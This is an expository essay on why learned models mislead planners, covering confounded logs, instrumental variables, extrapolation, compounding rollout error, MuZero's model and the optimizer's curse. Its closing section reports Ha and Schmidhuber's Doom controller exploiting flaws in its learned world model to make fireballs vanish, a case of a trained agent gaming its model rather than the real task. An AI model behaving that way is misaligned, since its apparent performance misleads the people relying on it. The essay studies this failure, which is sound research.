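The most direct remedy is to randomise the action. If a coin flip decides the route, ice can't influence the choice, P(u|o,a) equals P(u|o), and the fast route's success rate in the log is 62.5%. This assumes that someone is allowed to randomise and can accept the extra failures. For the courier company the harm is small. Trips chosen by coin flip succeed 71.25% of the time, 13 percentage points below the old driver's rate, so 200 of them would mean about 26 extra late parcels. About 100 of these trips would use the fast route, which is enough to tell 62.5% from 80% with fair confidence. In medicine an extra failure can mean a death, and Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care is usually unethical.

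Another remedy is to record the missing cause. With a thermometer in every van, the fitted model learns the 95% and 30% success rates separately, and the argument about complete states applies again. If the planner can also read the thermometer, it takes the fast route only on dry days and succeeds 87.5% of the time. If the readings exist only in the old log, the planner can still average over dry and icy days, get the correct 62.5% for the fast route, and choose the slow one. This remedy assumes that the engineers know what the driver was reacting to and have recorded all of it. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) covers the case where the data include only part of the hidden cause, and assumes that this part is enough to identify the action's effect.

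Even a rough measurement of the hidden variable can help. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests in three simulated settings, including one where a doctor chooses doses for patients whose sensitivity nobody has recorded. A policy that used a noisy but unbiased measure of the hidden variable earned about 65% more reward than one that ignored it. This figure probably overstates how well the method corrects for confounding, because the better policy also used the measurement when choosing actions, and more information about the patient should improve a policy even if the data contain no confounding.

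When neither remedy is possible, economists look for an instrument, a variable that affects the action but has no other connection with the outcome. In the flaxseed market, growing weather can serve as the instrument. If a good season raises w by 10, the price falls by 5 and sales rise by 5. Dividing the change in sales by the change in price gives −1, the true slope of demand. The method uses only the price variation that comes from the weather and ignores the variation that comes from buyers. The Incidental Economist's *Instrumental Variable History and Intuition* reports that P.G. Wright first used the method in 1928, on flaxseed, and that other economists overlooked it until the 1940s.

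An instrument depends on an assumption that we can't fully test with the data. For example, flaxseed is pressed for linseed oil, which is used in paint. If the weather that ruins the flax crop also stops people from painting their houses, it shifts demand as well as supply, and the estimate is wrong again.

### The quarrel over instruments

Since the early 1990s, many economists have organized their work around instruments and "natural experiments", in which some accident assigns people to a treatment more or less at random. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who wrote the textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, are leading advocates of this design-based approach. They rely on knowing how the variation in treatment arose, and distrust results that depend on a detailed theory of how people behave. Defenders of structural estimation, including Michael Keane and James Heckman, prefer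 to write down such a theory and estimate its parameters.

Keane (2010), in *Structural vs. atheoretic approaches to econometrics*, argues that both approaches depend on assumptions and differ only in that the structural approach states them. His example is the American draft lottery of the Vietnam War, which looks like a perfect instrument. The lottery assigned men random numbers by date of birth, and only those with low numbers were liable to the draft. Angrist (1990) used it to estimate that military service cut the later earnings of white men by about 15%.

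Keane replies with an example in which every man would earn $100 without serving. Service raises earnings by 20% for a fifth of men, who volunteer whatever their draft number. It lowers earnings by 20% for the rest, who serve only if drafted. The average effect over all men is −12%. If the draft takes a fifth of the men liable to it, average earnings are $100.80 among liable men, 36% of whom serve, and $104 among the others, 20% of whom serve. Dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in service gives −$20, or −20%. This is the effect on the men who serve only if drafted, because the lottery doesn't change whether the volunteers serve.

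Guido Imbens and Angrist had already shown in 1994 that an instrument measures, at best, the effect on people whose behavior it changes. So a design-based economist can answer that −20% is correct for the men who served because of the lottery. In many policy debates that is the right group to ask about. But a planner needs the effect on the trips it will make, which may be quite different.

Suppose the fast route has a toll, which the city waives on randomly chosen days. On dry days the waiver changes nothing, but on icy days it raises the old driver's use of the fast route from 10% to 30%. Over all days, use rises from 50% to 60% and success falls from 84.25% to 79.25%. Using the waiver as an instrument therefore gives an estimated effect of −50 points. This is correct on ice, but over all days, sending every van down the fast route would lower success by only 17.5 points compared with the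 slow one. If the waiver had changed only dry-day trips, the estimate would have been +15 points, and the planner would have gone back to taking the fast route in all weather.

Sometimes an instrument doesn't measure the effect on any group. Keane points out that the draft lottery kept some men in college, because students could avoid the draft, and pulled others out. An estimate of the value of schooling based on the lottery would mix the two groups, and nobody could interpret the result. Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argue more generally that the method fails when people differ freely both in how they choose and in how they respond.

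Keane also criticizes his own side, saying that structural economists need to put far more effort into validating their models. Todd and Wolpin (2023) now see the two approaches as complementary, and repeat the structural side's old complaint that design-based work can't predict a program's effects before anyone has tried it. This is a serious limitation for a planning agent, since it usually evaluates a policy that nobody has followed.

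### Hidden causes that engineers create

The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning even when the agent gathered all its own data. Predicting whole camera images is slow, so many agents, including MuZero, use a partial model, which predicts only some quantities, such as rewards, from the starting state and a list of planned actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) showed that if the policy receives information along the way that the model does not, that information acts as a confounder.

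Their example is an agent that walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal chance. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The plan "visit the forest, then hug" is therefore worth 0.25. But an experienced agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies, so a model that sees only the actions learns that hugging earns close to 1. (A language model has a related problem when it treats actions it wrote itself as evidence about the situation.)

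In a second version, the agent can stay at home and earn 0.6, which beats the 0.5 that even a perfect policy earns in the forest. Rezende and colleagues trained a partial model on data from an agent that acted correctly in the forest 90% of the time. With such data, the model's value for hugging should be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. A new policy trained inside this model chose the forest. The model predicted that the policy would earn more than 0.6, but it earned less. They also computed the models that 500 random policies would produce in the first version of the task. The better the old policy was, the more over-optimistic the model became, as with the drivers.

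The bear example is a toy case, but planning with partial models was also visibly worse in a small version of Pac-Man. MuZero performed surprisingly well in the forest task. One reason is that its estimate for the *first* action is sound, since the agent has not yet seen anything that the model leaves out.

The repair is neat. Many agents first pick an intended action and then, with a small probability, replace it with a random one in order to explore. Rezende and colleagues gave the model the intended action z as well as the executed action a. Among steps with the same intention, only chance decides which action the agent executes, so comparing them is fair. The model then averages over intentions:

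p(outcome | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z) p(outcome | z, a)

where do(a) means that the agent takes action a regardless of circumstances.

The old driver's log could be repaired in the same way if a computer had occasionally overruled him. When he intends to take the fast route, the road is probably dry, and the fast route succeeds 88.5% of the time. When he intends to take the slow route and the computer sends him down the fast one, it succeeds 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 30% = 36.5% of the time. He has each intention on half the trips, so the fast route's average success rate is 62.5%, which is correct even though the log doesn't record ice. A planner that knows his intention can do better by following it, succeeding 84.25% of the time, as often as the driver himself.

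This works because engineers can read the intention from their own agent's program. Logs of human behavior almost never contain it. Without some random overruling, the model also has no trips to learn from in which intention and action differ. Models that predict every observation in full don't need the repair, provided the policy had no information beyond those observations.

### Confounded decision processes

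A growing literature studies the harder case of logs that somebody else produced. It usually assumes a confounded Markov decision process, in which a hidden variable affects the action, the reward and the next state at once. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) explains that the environment is an ordinary Markov decision process when the hidden part is included, and only the dataset is incomplete. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the old policy has access to the hidden variable, but the new one has to act on the recorded state alone.

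Robots can face this situation without any human in the loop. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes training data collected in a controlled environment by an agent with better sensors than the agent that will learn from the data. The newest work also covers single decisions, such as which treatment to give. As in the ice example, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) traces the problem to the fact that selecting the records with a given action also changes the mix of hidden conditions among them.

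Most of the remedies resemble those that economists use. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) combines instruments with pessimism, which lowers the predicted value of plans that the data cover poorly. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos instead use proxies, which are traces that a lasting hidden condition leaves in what the agent observes before and after each action. With enough proxies, one can work out the condition's average effect without measuring the condition itself.

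The experiment simulated an intensive care unit with four recorded health states, three levels of treatment and a hidden risk profile, high or low, that stayed with the patient for the nine-hour episode. The simulated doctor could see the profile. A model fitted in the ordinary way predicted the next hour well, but its errors grew quickly when it ran on its own predictions. The corrected model had a smaller error from the second step onward. Yet the policy learned with it achieved only about 1.4% more reward, so the ordinary model's large forecast errors did little harm to decisions in this experiment.

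The method corrects the reward, but it still uses a transition model averaged over the kinds of patient to whom the old doctor gave each treatment. The proof also requires the matrix relating the full states to the recorded ones to be invertible. The simulation has eight full states (four levels of health times two risk profiles) but only four recorded ones, so its matrix is eight by four and has no inverse. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the example.

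Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point out that the proxies fail if the hidden condition is drawn independently at every step. A patient's frailty lasts, so the first few hours of readings contain clues to it. But if ice on one trip is independent of ice on the next, past deliveries give no information about current ice, and the courier company will have to buy the thermometers or decide by coin flip.

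## Prediction error outside the training data and over many steps

Putting a thermometer in every van would solve the courier company's ice problem, but its planner could still fail because a fitted model is an approximation even when the log records everything that matters. The model can predict the logged trips almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about trips that no driver made.

### A straight line that fits almost perfectly

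Suppose an action is a number a between 0 and 1, and its true payoff is a − a². There is no noise and no hidden cause. The behaviour policy spread its actions evenly over the range from 0 to 0.3, and the engineers fit a straight line to the results by least squares. They get

predicted payoff = 0.7a + 0.015

On that range the line is never wrong by more than 0.015, and it accounts for about 99% of the variation in payoff. Test results on held-out actions from the same range would look excellent.

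The line slopes upward, so a planner that can choose any action up to 1 picks a = 1. The model predicts a payoff of 0.715 for that action, but the true payoff is 0. The best action, a = 0.5, yields 0.25, and even a = 0.3, at the edge of the data, yields 0.21.

The size of the error follows a simple rule:

predicted payoff − true payoff = (a − 0.15)² − 0.0075

Prediction error grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. A little extrapolation helps here, since any action between 0.3 and 0.7 beats the best action in the data. Past 0.7, the planner would have done better to stay at 0.3. But the engineers can't tell from the fitted line where that limit is.

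More data from the same range would not change the line. A better choice of curve would help, because a quadratic fitted to the same data recovers a − a² exactly. However, the quadratic improves the fit by at most 0.015 at any point, which ordinary measurement noise could easily hide. Many other curves would also fit well up to 0.3 but diverge beyond it. In Lucas's terms, the line is roughly structural relative to policies that stay within the old range, and reduced-form relative to other policies.

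Neural networks are more flexible than straight lines, so their errors outside the data may not grow in the same way. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy moved away from the original one. It rose more slowly when the model had been trained on more data, so extra data from the original policy helped even with actions that policy rarely took.

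### How errors compound

Each prediction in a rollout is the input to the next, so an early mistake carries over into every later step. The mistake also means that the model's next input may not resemble any real state in its training data.

Let δ be the largest one-step error the model makes on real states along the path. Let L be the factor by which the model stretches a small difference between two inputs. The error e after each step then obeys

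eₜ₊₁ ≤ L eₜ + δ

With δ = 0.01, the error after 50 steps is at most 0.1 if L is 0.9, 0.5 if L is 1, and 11.6 if L is 1.1. The first case is like a ball settling into a bowl, because different starting points lead to the same resting place. The second is like a van on an open road, because if the model places the van ten metres too far forward, the error stays at about ten metres. The third resembles a van that misses a ferry by a minute and arrives two hours late, because a small early error grows into a large one.

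*SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models in small simulated environments. One of them, MoSim, had fairly low error over short periods, but its error grew exponentially with rollout length. The other three models' errors grew much less. In a task where a spinning object gradually comes to rest, errors even fell over time. One-step accuracy was evidently a poor guide to accuracy over long rollouts.

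Text world models can also carry errors forward over many steps. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a made-up fact into a model's summary of the current situation. The false fact persisted in a model that fed its own predictions back in as input, but its effect faded in a model that reasoned its way to a later state without feeding them back in.

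Newer methods have made long rollouts more usable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 models instead of the usual handful, and rescales the networks' internal signals so that a bound on the error grows only linearly with the number of steps. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer imagined rollouts led to better robot policies over the range tested. A competing type of model began to drift at about step 50, and by step 100 its predictions were severely corrupted in all three sample runs from one set of tasks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews many such remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem, which is worst where the dynamics change abruptly, such as when a robot's hand touches an object.

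### The simulation lemma

How much can a small one-step error distort the value of a long plan? Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh answered this in 2002 with a result called the simulation lemma. Run the same policy in the real environment and in the model. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model's expected reward is never off by more than ε_R. For the next-state probabilities, add up the absolute differences between the model and the truth over all next states, and let ε_T be the largest this total can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma as

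|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T / (2(1−γ)²)

where V is the policy's expected discounted return in the environment and V̂ is its return in the model.

The proof first bounds the error at each step. The reward can be wrong by up to ε_R, and the model can place a probability of up to ε_T/2 on the wrong next states. The half appears because excess probability on some states is matched by a shortfall on others. Starting from a wrong state can change the return by at most 1/(1−γ), the largest possible return. Adding this up over the effective horizon, which is also 1/(1−γ), gives the squared term, because an error can occur at any step and affect the rewards after it. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times longer and the second term 110 times larger.

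This bound can be far too pessimistic, as some examples with exact rewards show:

| γ | Probability misplaced at each step | Largest possible return | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

In the last row, the original bound allows an error almost five times larger than any possible return. The old proof charges for a fresh 5% of misplaced probability at every step, which adds up to more than 100% after 20 steps. But probability that has already gone astray can't go astray again. Lobel and Parr instead track the share that the model still places correctly, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. This gives

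|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1 − γ(1−ε_T/2))

No general bound can be tighter, because a two-state example reaches it exactly. In the real environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but in the model it has a probability of ε_T/2 at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. If the model's rewards are exact, this error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−ε_T/2). If γ is 0.99 and the model assigns 1% probability to the wrong state at each step, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

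The squared horizon is still correct for very small errors, since the original lemma is the best linear approximation to the new bound near zero error. Lobel and Parr also show that a policy optimised in the model falls short of the true optimum by at most twice the bound. The bound is doubled because the model's value estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

These results assume a limit on the model's error at every state, which logged data can't establish. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound that averages the one-step error over d^π, the visit distribution of the policy being evaluated. Jiang describes the error as growing linearly with the horizon, but only because the formula keeps the largest possible return as a separate factor.

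Jiang also points out that methods without a model accumulate error at least as fast in theory, so accumulation alone can't explain why learned models have such a bad reputation. A more likely cause is the way engineers measure one-step error. The lemma requires accurate next-state *probabilities*, but many networks output a single next state, and training minimises its distance from the real one. A predicted camera image can closely match the real one pixel by pixel and still show an impossible scene. A small distance is harmless if similar states have similar values, but an error of two minutes around the depot's 17:00 closing time can change the value sharply.

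### Short rollouts from real states

Stopping each rollout early limits how far errors can compound. Janner and colleagues built this precaution into model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which became one of the most widely copied methods in the field. The agent stores every real state it visits. It then picks stored states at random, runs the model for k steps from each under the current policy, and trains the policy on the results. Sutton's Dyna is the special case where k = 1. MBPO trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that can also learn from real experience alone.

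The first theoretical results in "When to Trust Your Model" (Janner et al., 2019) suggest not using the model at all. The paper proves that a policy's real return is at least its predicted return minus a penalty. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model is perfect on the old policy's data. If the new policy shifts 1% of its probability to different actions, the penalty is 400, although no policy can earn more than 100. A second bound, for short rollouts of k model steps, is always best at k = 0. Both bounds assume the worst about the model's error under the new policy.

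Janner and colleagues therefore put in the model's error under the new policy, ε_m, which they could estimate from experiments like the one described earlier. Their penalty then simplifies to

2r_max [γᵏ ε_π/(1−γ) + k ε_m] / (1−γ)

where r_max is the largest reward and ε_π is the distance between the old and new policies. Longer rollouts reduce the first term, because they reveal more about where the new policy leads, but they increase the second. An extra step is worth taking as long as γᵏ ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more.

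*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares short rollouts to using a structural model that is valid only locally. The agent uses the model for a few steps around states it has actually visited, then relies on a learned estimate of long-run value. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a decision's consequences may come after a short rollout ends, so a rollout that helps with learning is no evidence that a plan is safe in the long run.

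MBPO learned quickly on the simulated robots in OpenAI Gym, a popular set of test tasks. After 300,000 real steps, it controlled a four-legged "ant" as well as SAC did after 3 million. For a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The hopper model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet these produced worse policies than short ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

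### The same method on other tasks

MBPO's advantage over SAC depends on the benchmark. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) ran MBPO on six Gym tasks and on 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine. MBPO beat SAC in Gym, but in six of the DeepMind tasks (seven by their later count) it never improved on a random policy, while SAC learned normally.

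Compounding error can't explain these failures, because Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used one-step rollouts throughout. In the failing tasks, the models were inaccurate even on their own training data. Their average error settled above 25%, and above 100% for the hoppers, compared with well below 25% in Gym. Replacing the model with the true simulator let MBPO learn some of the tasks it had failed, but it still learned no faster than SAC in four of the six tasks tested. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap was fundamental.

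Barkley and Fridovich-Keil soon overturned much of their own earlier conclusion. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) traced the failures to two ordinary design choices. First, MBPO's network predicts the next state and the reward together. Rewards in the DeepMind tasks never exceed 1, and because the states and rewards differed in scale, training did little to fit the reward. For a humanoid learning to stand, the predicted rewards clustered near zero, and these predictions made up 95% of the data that the policy learned from. Second, the network predicted the change in state, which made its predictions much more uncertain in these tasks.

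Putting rewards and states on the same scale and predicting the next state directly let MBPO beat SAC in five of the seven tasks where it had failed. Neither change was enough alone. Two MBPO variants that filter out or penalise uncertain predictions also failed on the standing humanoid, and the same two changes fixed them. The two hopper tasks remained unsolved, partly because a contact sensor's reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. Short rollouts are still a sound idea, but they only limit how errors accumulate and can't correct a model whose first step is wrong.

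### Training the model for the decision

The neglected reward is an extreme case of what Lambert and colleagues called objective mismatch, in which engineers train the model to predict accurately but then use it to earn reward. To reduce the mismatch, they gave more weight to training examples close to an expert's path, which helped in the pole-balancing task when data were scarce. However, this method requires knowing a good path in advance. Planners also did worse when all the training data lay too close to that path, because the model was then unreliable after any small deviation.

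*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers that propose remedies. Some reweight the data toward what the current policy will encounter. Others derive the model and the policy from a single objective, as Eysenbach and colleagues do, or pass the planner's results back through the model during training. The most common approach trains the model to predict values (expected future returns) instead of states.

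The argument for this approach is that models have limited capacity. Wei and colleagues note that a model of a complex environment may keep some error even with infinite data, because no setting of its parameters matches the environment exactly. It then matters which errors remain. Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2021), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, give the example of a self-driving car deciding whether to stop at a red light. Predicting how the leaves on nearby trees will move uses capacity but doesn't help the car decide. In their tests in a small environment, a model trained for the decision did better than a conventional one when model capacity was limited.

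A value-aware model is trained to make this difference small:

Σ p̂(s'|s,a) V(s') − Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

Here p̂ is the model's predicted distribution over next states, p is the true distribution, both sums run over next states, and V(s') is the value of next state s'. If two next states have the same value, the model can predict one in place of the other without changing its sum.

But a state's value depends on the policy. Suppose the courier company has two depots, one of which has a fast charger that no driver uses. Under the drivers' old habits the depots have the same value, so a value-aware model can treat them as one place. A new policy that uses the charger would need to tell them apart. A model that predicted the full next state would still distinguish them.

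A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the correct value for every policy in the set. To guarantee that planning finds the best policy, the set has to include every deterministic policy. Hurwicz's definition of a structural relation has the same form, with policy changes in place of policies.

### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero is the best-known system of this kind. Its model turns the current situation into a list of numbers and updates the list for each planned action. The list does not have to describe the next board or screen. Training compares the model's predicted rewards, values and action probabilities over several steps with those from real play. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a version of this training as a way to pursue value equivalence.

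In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2024) tested how well MuZero's learned model handles policies other than the one that gathered its training data. They trained 30 agents on pole balancing, 30 on landing a simulated spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. In all three tasks, the agent sees the complete state, and an action taken in a given state always has the same result, so neither missing information nor chance can explain the model's errors.

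In the first comparison, the agent followed its usual policy. The model's predicted rewards almost exactly matched the true ones over short periods, but their error grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were ten steps for the first two tasks and five for Breakout. The model had been trained on these same horizons.

They then scored every possible sequence of eight actions in pole balancing and of four in the other tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's behavior became less varied.

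Another test used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In pole balancing and spacecraft landing, early models made large errors about later, better policies. This is a serious weakness in a planner, because the policies it most needs to evaluate are the ones better than its own. (The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.)

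Finally, He and colleagues measured how much the learned model helps with planning. MuZero's search normally favors actions that its policy network rates highly, and uses a second network to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. The researchers replaced those estimates with random play inside the model and let some searches treat all actions equally. Without the policy network's guidance, search with the learned model worked to some extent in pole balancing, though much worse than with the true rules, and failed completely in spacecraft landing and Breakout. When the policy network guided the search, planning improved modestly on the network's own choices in pole balancing and spacecraft landing, but not in Breakout.

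The policy network saves time, and in pole balancing it also kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model's errors were smaller. According to He and colleagues, this may limit the harm from model errors, even though the network wasn't designed for that purpose.

These results show that MuZero's model is clearly a reduced-form model, because its accuracy depended on which policy was acting even though the rules of the three tasks never changed. The model is still very useful, since MuZero matched the best earlier programs at Go and chess by gradually improving its policy and gathering new data as it did so. Systems that add other training goals, such as predicting the next image, may generalize better, but He and colleagues did not test them.

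### Two counterexamples to MuZero's training loss

Jiang constructed two small problems in which training a model to predict rewards over several steps, as MuZero does, fails. In the first, the agent arrives at state A or state C with equal probability, whatever it does. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right gives the reverse. A wrong model predicts that the agent always arrives at a third state, B, where both actions give a reward of 0.5.

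The data come from an agent that acts at random. The true model samples whether the agent reached A or C independently of what happened, so its predicted reward is off by 1 half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. The wrong model always predicts 0.5 and is always off by 0.5, for an average squared error of 0.25. Training therefore selects the wrong model, even with unlimited data. A policy that observes the state before choosing earns 1, but the wrong model predicts that it earns 0.5.

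Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, identify the general fault. When a model makes random predictions, the loss includes the variance of those predictions, so training favors models whose predictions vary too little. The researchers correct this by drawing several predictions, estimating their variance and subtracting it from the loss. In tests on small random problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. It clearly improved a MuZero-style agent on simulated humanoids but made less difference on simulated dogs.

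In Jiang's example, the correction would bring both models to 0.25. Training would no longer favor the wrong model, but it still wouldn't distinguish between the two, because A, B and C are all worth 0.5 to an agent that acts at random. MuZero's own model makes deterministic predictions, so the variance problem doesn't arise. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can predict values correctly even in a random environment. State B's value is correct in this way for the random agent, but wrong for one that looks first.

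The second example has no randomness in the environment. An agent chooses left or right H times, and only the last choice affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. A wrong model uses the whole sequence of choices and predicts the correct reward for every sequence except going right every time, for which it predicts 100. If the training data come from random choices, that sequence appears with probability (1/2)ᴴ. For 30 choices, this is less than one in a billion, so the training data would almost certainly not reveal the error. A planner using this model would go right every time and get a reward of 0.

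Every step of that plan is common in the data, since the random agent goes right half the time at each stage. A model trained one step at a time to give high probability to the real next state would therefore learn the true dynamics from a modest amount of data. Jiang concedes that one could blame the failure in this example on poor coverage, because most of the states the wrong model predicts never occur in reality.

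## How planning seeks out the model's errors

In Jiang's second example, the planner always picks the one sequence that the model overrates, because the error makes that sequence look best. Jiang designed the example to be extreme, but a milder version of the problem arises whenever a planner compares many plans using a model with ordinary random errors.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

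Suppose the courier company's planner compares routes that all have a true value of 0. The model's estimate for each route has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the highest one. Since every route's true value is 0, that highest estimate is entirely error, and it averages about 1.5 for 10 routes, 2.5 for 100, and 3.2 for 1,000.

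Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave this selection effect its name. They showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if the estimates are unbiased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting. If V̂ᵢ is the estimated value of plan i, then

E[maxᵢ V̂ᵢ] ≥ maxᵢ E[V̂ᵢ]

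The left side is the average predicted value of the plan the planner picks. If the estimates are unbiased, the right side is the true value of the best plan, and the chosen plan can't be worth more than that.

The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose estimates had a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment was 0.85 when the options were equally good. It was 0.54 when the true values were 1 apart and 0.07 when they were 3 apart, according to their 2007 correction. The original paper had understated the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.00 because of a mistake in the simulation.

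A plan that turns out worse than predicted may still have been the best one available. If all the routes are equally good, for example, the planner can't choose badly. Its choices suffer when the model is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose a familiar route is worth 1 and the model predicts this exactly, while every unfamiliar route is worth 0 and the model's prediction for it has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner wrongly prefers an unfamiliar route 16% of the time when there is one to consider, 82% of the time when there are 10, and almost always when there are 100. A wider search would improve the decision if the model were accurate, but here it makes the decision worse.

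The remedy in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* is to start with a prior belief about the options' values and use Bayes' rule to adjust each estimate. Suppose the true values of unfamiliar routes vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Bayes' rule then shrinks each estimate to a fifth of its size. The best of 1,000 unfamiliar routes looks worth about 3.6 before the adjustment and 0.7 after it, so the planner stays on the familiar route. But this adjustment requires knowing how reliable each estimate is, which a fitted model usually doesn't provide.

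### Errors that plans share

Plans usually overlap, so their errors are correlated. The shared part of the error raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it doesn't affect which plan the planner chooses. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected overestimate is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 routes looks worth about 1.25 instead of 2.5.

Correlation helps less when plans have many steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps with two equally good actions at each, giving 1,024 plans, and the model misjudges the value of every action by an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. In a random plan, the errors partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 3.2. The planner picks the action the model rates higher at each step, so the errors in its plan mostly add up, to 5.6 on average. If all the plans had independent errors of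 the same size as a random plan's, the average would be about 10. But with 100 steps, the chosen plan is overestimated by 56 on average, while the standard deviation for a random plan is only 10. The chosen plan's error grows in proportion to the plan's length, while a random plan's typical error grows with the square root of the length.

### Errors that models share

An analyst may try to correct for the selection effect by fitting a second model to data that the first one didn't use, then evaluating the chosen plan with the second model. This works against random errors, because the second model is unlikely to repeat them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that it can fail badly when the errors are systematic.

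If an engineer splits the data on actions between 0 and 0.3 in half and fits a straight line to each half, the two lines are nearly identical. Both predict a reward of about 0.7 for the action a = 1, whose true reward is zero, so the second line seems to confirm the first. A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve this, because engineers regularise such models (add a penalty to stop them from fitting noise), which pulls estimates toward zero where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the model family includes the truth, the old data came from random assignment and the model is accurate on held-out data, yet the false gain can be arbitrarily large.

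Bastani and colleagues also searched the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers from the past decade that reported gains from a data-driven policy. All but two had estimated those gains with a fitted model. To see how large the false gains might be in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated matching refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, which is within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of real refugees.

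This is strong evidence against the method, but it doesn't prove that the published gains were false. Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to two of the research teams before posting it, and they report that one team has since established gains without relying on a model's predictions.

### The agent that extinguished fireballs

The classic demonstration in reinforcement learning is Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which uses a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

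Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary search to find the settings of its 1,088 parameters that kept the player alive longest.

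In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller could also read the second network's internal memory, which probably contributed. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

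Their remedy was to make the model more random. The second network outputs a mixture of several possible next frames, each with a probability, and the program samples one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how random this sampling is. Near zero the program almost always picks the likeliest outcome, and above 1 it picks unlikely outcomes more often than the network's own probabilities suggest. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in 100 real games:

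| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

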